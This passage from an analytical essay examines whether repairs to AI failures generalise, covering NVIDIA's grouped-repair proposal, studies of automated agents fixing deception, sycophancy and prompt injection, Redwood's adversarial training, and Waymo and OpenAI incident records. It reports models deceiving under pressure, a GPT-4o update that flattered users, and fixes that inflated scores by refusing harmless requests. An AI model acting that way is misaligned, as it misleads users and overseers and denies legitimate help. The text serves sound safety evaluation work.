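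The model also leaves out the possibility that a repair brings back an old failure. NVIDIA's claim that this simplification affects both methods equally seems doubtful. If one-by-one repairs break one situation for every two they fix, half the progress is lost. A group repair that fixes ten situations and breaks two loses only a fifth. But a group repair could also break far more than two, because it changes the system's behaviour in more situations.

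The most important assumption is that developers know which failures belong to each group. They would have to recognise the shared cause after seeing one failure, and a successful repair would have to work on every member of the group. In practice, a car might miss a fire truck because the truck's flashing lights interfere with the camera, and miss a school bus because the training data contained few stopped buses. Training on both vehicles would then be two repairs. If each group contains only one situation, the group method is worse than one-by-one repair because it makes the same repairs with a lower chance of success.

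NVIDIA's main example of a repair that was too narrow is the fire truck and the school bus, but the evidence is too thin to show that a real repair failed to carry over. NVIDIA infers from a lack of reports of further crashes that the developer had repaired the fire-truck failure. For the school bus, it cites an article whose title describes a Tesla knocking down child-sized dummies, which suggests a staged test. The titles of the two cited articles also name different Tesla products, Autopilot and FSD.

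To find the groups, NVIDIA proposes using language models to extract the conditions a system must handle from written requirements, such as a driver's handbook. A fire truck parked across a motorway at night would involve yielding to public service vehicles, taking care near flashing lights and driving in poor visibility. Developers would map each failure to these conditions and look for patterns, and they could map the training data the same way. If the system does poorly on a condition that has few training examples, it probably needs more data, but if there are plenty, the developers should change how the system learns. NVIDIA reports no trial of this method and lists six unsolved problems, including how to find all the conditions.

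NVIDIA accepts that one-by-one repair is sometimes the better choice. It takes little time and money, fits how companies respond to incidents, and suits urgent failures. It may also be enough when the possible failures are few or share no causes. For some products, such as a generator of memes meant to go viral, the goal keeps changing, and users' reactions may be the most reliable guide.

Another reason to start with the narrow repair is that a single failure could belong to many different classes, and it often takes a second failure to see what the two have in common. A team can patch the first case immediately, record it, and attempt the broader repair when related cases turn up or when tests on variations of the first reveal the cause.

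### The cost of finding more kinds of failure

Repairing the condition is more attractive if new kinds of failure become very expensive to find. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, estimate that cost for language models. They assume that, within one fixed use such as contract review, the number q of different kinds of failure found after T observed failures is at most

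q = A + σ × ln T

A and σ are constants that depend on the use. Solving for T shows that finding Δq more kinds multiplies the required number of observed failures by e^(Δq/σ), provided that the number of kinds found grows as fast as the limit allows. With σ = 1.85, finding five more kinds requires about 15 times as many observed failures, and finding ten more requires about 220 times as many.

These numbers rest on very little data. Arbuzov and colleagues calculated σ from one published classification, which sorts at least 10,000 failures into 17 categories. They set A to zero and divided 17 by ln 10,000. Two other classifications, of mistakes in code and in mathematics, extend the range down to 0.87. Each classification gives only the final number of categories, and nobody has published how that number grew as more failures came in, so the data can't show whether the growth is logarithmic.

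Arbuzov and colleagues also consider a power law, in which q grows in proportion to T^b, and roughly estimate b at 0.24 to 0.32. Starting from 17 categories, the assumptions give very different costs:

| Assumed growth | Five more kinds | Ten more kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, σ = 0.87 | 313 times as many failures | About 98,000 times |
| Logarithmic, σ = 1.85 | 15 times | About 220 times |
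| Power law, b = 0.24 | 2.9 times | 6.9 times |
| Power law, b = 0.32 | 2.2 times | 4.2 times |

In all four rows, each new kind of failure takes more effort to find than the last, but a team couldn't use the numbers to plan a budget. Arbuzov and colleagues say the numbers still need a direct test, which would mean repeatedly sampling failures from one fixed use and counting the kinds found.

The categories are also much broader than the failure classes a team has to repair. In one of the classifications, two error types account for 86% of failures on HumanEval, the set of programming problems. The larger of the two, AssertionError, usually means only that a program ran and gave a wrong answer, which can have many causes. Counting these labels therefore understates the number of failure classes.

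Some fixes reach an entire category of failure. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study in which language models wrote a program for each arithmetic problem and a computer ran it. This eliminated calculation mistakes, which had caused 30% of the failures. Nearly all the remaining failures were in reasoning or in understanding the question. Restricting a model to the words and symbols a format allows also prevents badly formatted output, even in untested cases. Such guarantees are possible only when a program can check the property exactly. An answer in the right format can still be false, and no simple program can check whether a car has detected a person under a coat.

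### Training against the worst class

For failures without an exact check, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua make the breadth of the fix part of the training goal. Their method builds on boosting, an older technique that repeatedly gives more weight to the examples a model gets wrong. Standard boosting can use only examples already in the training set, but their version applies to whole situations, whose variations can come from outside that set. It trains the model to minimise the worst-case loss defined in the first section.

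They describe this as a game between two players. Their search tool, Meteor, searches for the situation with the highest average loss, and training then changes the weights to lower that loss. Because each average covers many variations of a situation, the repair has to work on more than the scenes that revealed the failure.

Suppose that the average loss is 0.8 for fallen riders, 0.5 for half-hidden pedestrians and close to zero for everything else. Training on many kinds of fallen rider reduces the riders' loss to 0.1. The pedestrians are now the worst class, so the next round of training focuses on them. If that raises the riders' loss to 0.6, the overall measure, which is the worst class's loss, rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the new weights count as worse. The measure therefore penalizes a repair that undoes an earlier one, as long as the team keeps testing every class it has found.

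The repair's reach depends on how broadly someone has described the situation. Suppose a detector misses every pedestrian in a draped coat, and such people make up 2% of pedestrians at night. If the situation is "pedestrians at night", those misses add only 0.02 to its average loss, which hides the failure much as an ordinary average would. If the situation is one particular coat on one street, a repair may cover little else. NVIDIA's groups raise the same problem, since somebody has to decide which failures belong together.

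The measure also ignores how often a situation occurs and how much harm it does. It would count double parking and an aeroplane on the road equally, both of which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give as examples of the long tail. Weighting each situation by its frequency would bring back the main weakness of an average. If a situation is impossible to handle, such as a pedestrian who is invisible in thick fog, its loss may never fall, and training could keep working on it instead of on failures that can be repaired. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua report no measurements of how well the method works, so its advantages are still theoretical.

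### Ten fixes and tests they had not seen

The automated researchers mentioned earlier, which propose both a training method and its data, provide more direct evidence of how far fixes reach. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of ten failures, searching for a method that would improve a small open model. The failures included deception, sycophancy, invented facts and prompt injection, in which a model obeys an instruction hidden in a document it is reading. Each method could train for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a search lasted up to 48 hours.

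Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each, with scores running from 0 to 1, the researchers calculated the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 60%, 60% and 0% of the gaps has an ordinary mean of 40% but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving some benchmarks and leaving another unchanged.

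Chen and colleagues used a capability veto to reject any method whose 95% confidence interval on a test of general knowledge, school mathematics or instruction following lay entirely below the original model's. They also checked whether the fix carried over to one further benchmark for the failure, which the agents never saw.

The best methods also helped on the unseen benchmark and on larger models, which had to be trained in the same way. According to Anthropic's summary, the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the benchmarks used in the search. These results suggest that a fix can reach well beyond its training examples.

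How far a fix has been shown to reach beyond the cases seen depends on the unseen benchmark. For prompt injection, that benchmark tested agents that use software tools, which differs considerably from the benchmarks used in the search. For power seeking, it used other games from the same collection. One extra benchmark can also miss a gap. If a failure class has ten equally important situations and a fix works in eight, a test of three randomly chosen situations has a 47% chance of including neither of the two that still fail.

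Chen and colleagues also ran Petri audits on new conversations and scored the worst behaviour in each from 1 to 10. The best methods did better than the original models for almost every failure. For two of the failures, the team audited four methods with different ranks on the benchmarks used in the search. Lower scores are better:

| Method's rank in the search | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
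| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Best | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The best method closed about 86% of the gap to a perfect audit score of 1 for prompt injection, but only about 28% for deception. Anthropic reports that the search closed more than 80% of the gap on the deception benchmarks. The audit is stricter because one bad moment determines a conversation's score, but the model still behaved deceptively in many new situations, and the top-ranked method did not do measurably better there than those in the middle of the ranking. Because there were only four methods for each failure, Chen and colleagues treat this levelling off as an open question.

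The capability veto was fairly weak because each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a score could fall by up to about 11 to 13 percentage points without triggering it. The best methods lowered the score for following instructions on all ten failures, and on five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times, so the fixes probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

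### Attacking the repaired model

In an earlier Redwood Research study, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured how hard it was to find the failures that a repair had left behind. Their program continued short stories, and they wanted it never to add a sentence in which a character got hurt. They trained a classifier to reject such sentences, then paid people to find injuries it missed.

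The classifier trained on three kinds of missed examples. People wrote 1,492 candidates by hand, and a language model produced 12,514 paraphrases. People found another 4,904 using a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. Human labellers then checked which examples contained injuries. The team removed an ordinary example for each new one, so any improvement came from the kind of data, not the amount.

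| | Before the new examples | After all three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a missed injury by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in the ordinary test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The repair showed no effect on the ordinary test but clearly helped in the searches. Someone using the tool could still find about 18 missed injuries in an eight-hour day, down from about 37. The remaining ones were less severe and more often implied than stated, so the training had apparently worked better on direct descriptions than on the rest of the class. Both kinds of search resembled ones used to collect the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how the classifier would perform against a search that took an entirely different approach.

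Ziegler and colleagues kept the number of misses low by setting the classifier so strictly that it also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. That did little harm here, because the program could keep writing new sentences until one passed, but a car that stopped unnecessarily in a quarter of ordinary scenes would be useless.

The time it takes to find a failure can be a helpful measure for other systems, because it remains informative after a fixed test stops finding failures. It depends on who is searching, so a team should use the same people and tools before and after a repair, and add some searchers whose methods did not contribute to the training.

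### Fixes that work only where they are tested

Chen and colleagues repeated part of their study with a single benchmark as the target. For prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related held-out benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap on the other by 11.9%. A team that tested only on the target benchmark would have thought it had nearly solved the problem.

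They then ran a larger version with jailbreaks, in which three teams of eight agents each worked on a different benchmark. The agents' best methods typically closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. But when the researchers tested each team's winning method on three related measures it hadn't trained for, the average change was close to zero. For each winner, one measure improved and the other two got worse. Requiring progress on several different benchmarks therefore seems to be an important reason the main study's fixes carried over.

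A model can also improve its score by refusing more, which hides the failure instead of repairing it. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that the researchers rejected for excessive refusal closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for those they accepted. Some models answered as few as 6% of harmless requests. Such a model hasn't learned to recognise a jailbreak, and later training it to be more helpful might bring the original failure back.

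The same problem appeared when agents worked on ten safety measures at once in GLM-4-32B, a larger open model. A combined score reflected how many measures improved and by how much. The highest-scoring method reached 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests, and the best acceptable method scored 21.6. Of the 73 rejected methods, 69 failed the check for excessive refusal. Improving one safety measure rarely made another significantly worse, so the main conflict was between safety and answering harmless requests.

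The training method also affects how far a fix reaches. In a small experiment on sycophancy, agents limited to ordinary fine-tuning closed 37% to 41% of the gap on a benchmark about feedback, but only 1% to 2% on one about personal conflicts. When they could also train the model to match the probabilities it gives under better conditions, they closed 13% of the gap on personal conflicts, and with no restrictions they closed 33%. Each condition had only one search, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but changing the data alone did little for the personal-conflict benchmark.

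The best method for reducing deception targeted the condition behind the failure. The original model would state a fact correctly when asked plainly, then contradict it if the user pressured it or added a false claim to the prompt. Training the model to ignore all added text might have made it ignore legitimate instructions too, so the agent wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true claim and the other a false one. The model had to continue from the true claim and correct the false one, so the presence of added text did not indicate which response was right. The training data also included harmless added instructions that the model had to follow.

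Even a fix that passes several tests may work only in contexts like those tests, as Kutasov and colleagues found when they trained models on situations similar to their own scenarios. Test results can also mislead when the same test was used to develop the fix. In another of Chen and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, close to the released model's 72%. But Sonnet 5 had used that audit to choose its best data, so the score doesn't show how the model would behave outside it.

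Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model might well receive afterwards. Their method also needs a benchmark for the failure, and Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too new to have one. In that case, a team first has to build its own set of varied cases, and it should keep some types of situation out of training so that it can test the fix on them. For example, it can train a car on fire trucks and school buses, then test it on ambulances.

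## What happened to fixes that were shipped?

Companies rarely publish what a fix did after release. Waymo's robotaxis are an exception, because US carmakers must report safety defects to the government, and schools and police record some of the failures themselves. For chatbots, the closest equivalent is OpenAI's account of a ChatGPT update that it withdrew in 2025.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

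Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign, is extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street and stopped at such a bus. It then drove around the front of the bus and along its far side while students were getting off. A news report led the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that because Waymo's fleet was driving two million miles a week, it had probably done the same thing before.

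Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December. Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. In mid-September, most of the fleet received a software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road.

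The failure was therefore a regression. The priority feature was already in the software and had not caused this behaviour until the new prediction method made it harmful. A test of the predictions alone could easily have missed the problem, because the mistake appeared only when another part of the software acted on them.

Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating why Waymo cars were passing stopped buses more often. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. With the new software, a car no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with active signals. Waymo attributed 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault. The December recall was a formality because every affected car already had the correction.

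The September release probably explains only some of the incidents. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), Atlanta's schools had reported six cases since May. Any cases before the release must have had another cause, and a rise in the rate implies that there were some. In Austin, Texas, the school district had documented 19 violations by 20 November. Even if all 12 of Waymo's citations were from Austin, seven of the district's cases would remain unexplained.

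### The staged session in Austin

Austin's school district could check the fix because all 519 of its buses have cameras that record passing vehicles. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives the district's account of what followed. Waymo told the district on 5 November that updates were in place. By 20 November the district had counted five more violations, and its lawyer demanded that the cars stay off the roads while students travelled to and from school. Some of the cars involved may still have had the old software, because installation took until 17 November.

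Waymo refused to stop operating, and its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed that the November updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses*, 2025). But by 1 December the district had already reported a twentieth citation, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*.

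The district then offered its buses and a parking lot for tests. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. For four hours, district staff did whatever Waymo's team asked. The district's transportation director says the session took place in early December, while The Texas Tribune (2026) says only that Waymo collected data on the buses in December. *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, a commentary by Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, quotes a statement in which Waymo described the work as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions".

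The director says there were "another two or three violations" after the session. By mid-January the district's total had reached 24. A district police official told the Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning".

The staged data may still have been useful, because the cars that passed buses in December and January may have been running software that didn't use it. Waymo hasn't explained what it did with the recordings. It may have trained a detector on them, used them only for testing, or found that the cars already recognised all seven buses. If it did train on them, the new model also had to pass its tests before release. Even the November correction, which used no new data of this kind, took about a week from decision to first installation. The session also took place in a quiet parking lot, without the traffic that surrounds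 a bus on a real street.

### The wrong answer of 12 January

One of the later violations had a different cause from the one in the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, describes it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

Shortly before eight in the morning on 12 January, a school bus stopped on a street with several lanes in each direction and extended its stop arms. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other vehicles drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle drove past before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the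 stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

The November correction couldn't have prevented this. It changed how a car weighs a stopped school bus against the risk of blocking traffic, but this car drove on after a person told it that there was no bus with active signals. The person was wrong, but ideally the car would have recognised the signals without asking. Training it on more pictures of bus lights might have made that possible. A clearer video feed or better training might have helped the person answer correctly. Waymo could also have programmed the car to stay put whenever its own cameras showed an extended stop arm, whatever the person said. The NTSB is still investigating the cause, so it isn't known which of these would have worked.

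A Waymo car can pass a stopped school bus for at least two reasons, and fixing one leaves the other in place. For most of the 24 violations in Austin, nobody outside Waymo knows whether the car missed the signals, misjudged the traffic or received bad advice.

### Did the update help?

In November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query, which examines whether a recall has corrected the defect. The agency had found that most of the incidents it knew about happened after 17 November 2025, when the correction was fully installed. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, fewer than the 3,067 recalled. The published accounts don't explain the difference, which may only reflect cars leaving the fleet.

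NHTSA found that most incidents came after the update, but whether they became more frequent depends on how long each period was. If NHTSA had found 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the update was complete and 30 in the 20 weeks after it, 60% would have come afterwards, even though the weekly rate had fallen from 2.2 to 1.5. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA has withheld the total count. Without it, outsiders can't work out the real rates.

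The Austin district counted 19 violations in about 13 weeks of school before its November letter, and five more in about the next five weeks of school, allowing for holidays. At the earlier rate, there would have been about seven in those five weeks. Even if the rate had not changed, a count of five or fewer would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so the Austin count is consistent with either a modest improvement or no improvement.

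Peña's claim that the cars had become better than human drivers is also hard to check. Drivers of all kinds illegally pass Austin's buses a little over 7,000 times a year, or roughly 1,000 times in five weeks of school. Waymo's five violations are 0.5% of that, so its cars did better than average only if they accounted for more than 0.5% of all encounters with stopped buses. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, but neither the recall report nor the coverage of the new query includes the answer.

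The lack of citations since March is better evidence of progress. If violations had continued at one a week, Austin's cameras would almost certainly have caught several in the months of school since then. This assumes that the cars still drove near school buses as often as before, and that the district still issued a citation for each violation. But even if the problem is now solved, the November update can't have been the whole fix, because violations continued for weeks after it. Waymo had time to change the detector, the remote assistants' instructions and much else before March. Other companies can't learn from the repair unless Waymo publishes what it changed and when.

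### Limits that stood in for a fix

For three failures in 2026, Waymo or a regulator restricted where the cars could drive while the company worked on the software.

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. That day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood, according to its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It recalled 3,791 vehicles but had no final remedy, and NHTSA told Waymo that it would have to amend the report once it had one. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The first limits were probably too narrow, because they covered faster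 roads in conditions that Waymo expected to be dangerous, and streets can flood in other conditions.

Fixing the problem with freeway construction zones took longer and went worse. Waymo first reported it in June, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), before the remedy was finished, and amended the filing in July. Information about later events comes from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and from a summary of Waymo's next filing in *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, on the car enthusiasts' site AutoSpies.

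- 11 and 19 April: in six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past signs closing a ramp and enter planned construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved the cars' awareness of closures and their response to them.
- 18 May: seven cars near San Francisco drive between the cones that mark a closed lane. Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day.
- 16 June: Waymo begins to install new software, and on 25 June it starts to resume freeway driving.
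- 1 October to 9 November: cars enter closed freeway lanes 11 more times.
- 11 November: the DMV bans driverless Waymo cars from California's freeways.

The order of events suggests that the April repair was too narrow. In Phoenix, the cars had missed signs for planned closures. A company can partly deal with this by adding known roadworks to its maps. In May, the cars drove through a line of cones from the next lane. According to NHTSA's amended version of the filing, they had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard, or both. The June software addressed both causes and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in a construction zone.

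The June repair was broader but still incomplete. In one of the new incidents, three cars entered an active construction zone on Route 101 south of San Francisco. In another, a car tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV noted that these failures came despite an earlier restriction and corrective action by Waymo. It called the cars an "imminent hazard" and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), will lift its freeway ban only when Waymo shows that they can deal safely with construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

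Comparing the 13 incidents listed in spring with the 11 in autumn doesn't show how much the June software helped. The spring list leaves out what Waymo's filing calls "other events", the fleet grew in the meantime, and nobody has published the number of freeway miles in either period. Several cars also made the same mistake at about the same place, so a single badly placed cone could account for most of a month's total.

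Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One covers closed freeway lanes. Waymo has not finished a remedy for these, so it is again relying on a pause in freeway driving. The other covers police officers who direct traffic by hand. On 8 May, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at a junction, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a collision. Waymo finished installing a correction on 6 November, six months after the crash, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, its whole driverless fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

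In several of these cases, the car stopped for the school bus, noticed the water or obeyed the officer, and then acted wrongly. More pictures of buses, floods and police officers would do little to fix such failures, because the car had already detected these things. The mistake lies in how the software ranks one goal against another, or in how long it remembers an instruction. Before collecting images, a team should check whether the system missed the object at all.

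The recalls may also share a cause of the kind NVIDIA recommends looking for. Waymo's software may give too little weight to temporary rules in general, such as those that school buses, construction cones and hand signals impose in place of the usual rules of the road. The filings neither support nor rule out this explanation.

Waymo imposed the restrictions quickly. It limited driving near floods on the day of the incident, and on freeways within a day or two of each cluster in spring. Waymo says it will keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel while its driverless cars stay off them.

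### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them, endorsed bad ideas and encouraged their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

OpenAI meant the update to improve several things at once, including how the model used people's feedback, its memory of earlier conversations and the freshness of its data. One change added a reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

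A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that an honest answer earns 0.8 from the main reward and 0.5 from users, while a flattering one earns 0.6 and 0.9. If the user reward has weight w, the totals are

- honest answer: 0.8 + 0.5 × w
- flattering answer: 0.6 + 0.9 × w

The honest answer gets a higher reward as long as w is below 0.5, and above that the model learns to flatter. Even if each reward is sensible by itself, a small change in their balance can reverse the behaviour. OpenAI hasn't published the reward weights it used.

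The update passed OpenAI's automatic tests. It also did well in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small share of users given the new model with those of other users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly raised sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because the other results were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

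The A/B test was a poor check on this change because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that the new reward used. A model that had learned to please users would therefore score well.

Late on 27 April, OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do so because the old version still existed and had no comparable fault.

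Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the test scores were good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even subtle changes. OpenAI's account gives no rate of sycophancy before or after the update. Kutasov and colleagues' 2026 account of training Claude does give failure rates, but these come from staged scenarios and audits and don't show how often the released models misbehaved in use.

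### What case reports can and can't show

One documented failure is enough to disprove a claim that a problem is gone. The violation of 12 January disproved that claim for school buses, and the incidents of October and November disproved it for construction zones. A company can't explain these failures away as artefacts of an unrealistic benchmark. Case reports are also the only public source for some causes. Few outsiders would have guessed that a change in predicting traffic could make a car drive past a stopped school bus.

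The published cases can't show how often fixes work. Newspapers have little to report when a fix succeeds, so these cases would look bleak even if all of Waymo's other fixes had worked. Suppose a company ships 200 fixes in a year, of which 10 fail and 190 succeed. If the press covers half of the failures and one in a hundred of the successes, readers will hear about five failures and about two successes.

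Failures are also easier to see in some places than others. Austin's cameras made its violations easy to count, while a district without cameras might have had just as many and recorded none. Reports can rise or fall with the number of cars, the number of cameras or the interest of journalists. A total such as 24 can't be turned into a failure rate without knowing how many times the system handled the situation correctly. Counting those successes would also make a record with no failures informative. By the rule of three, 3,000 correct stops in a row would put the failure rate below about one in 1,000.

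A case report also cannot isolate what caused an improvement. Waymo's November release included other changes to how its cars behave around school buses, and OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. Companies also usually act after a cluster of failures, and some clusters are partly bad luck, so the count would often fall afterwards without any repair. A company could separate the effect of a fix from luck and other changes by installing it on a random half of its cars first and comparing the two halves over the same weeks. Waymo's correction reached its cars over 12 days, which is long enough to run such a comparison but probably too short to detect a difference in something that Austin recorded about once or twice a week.
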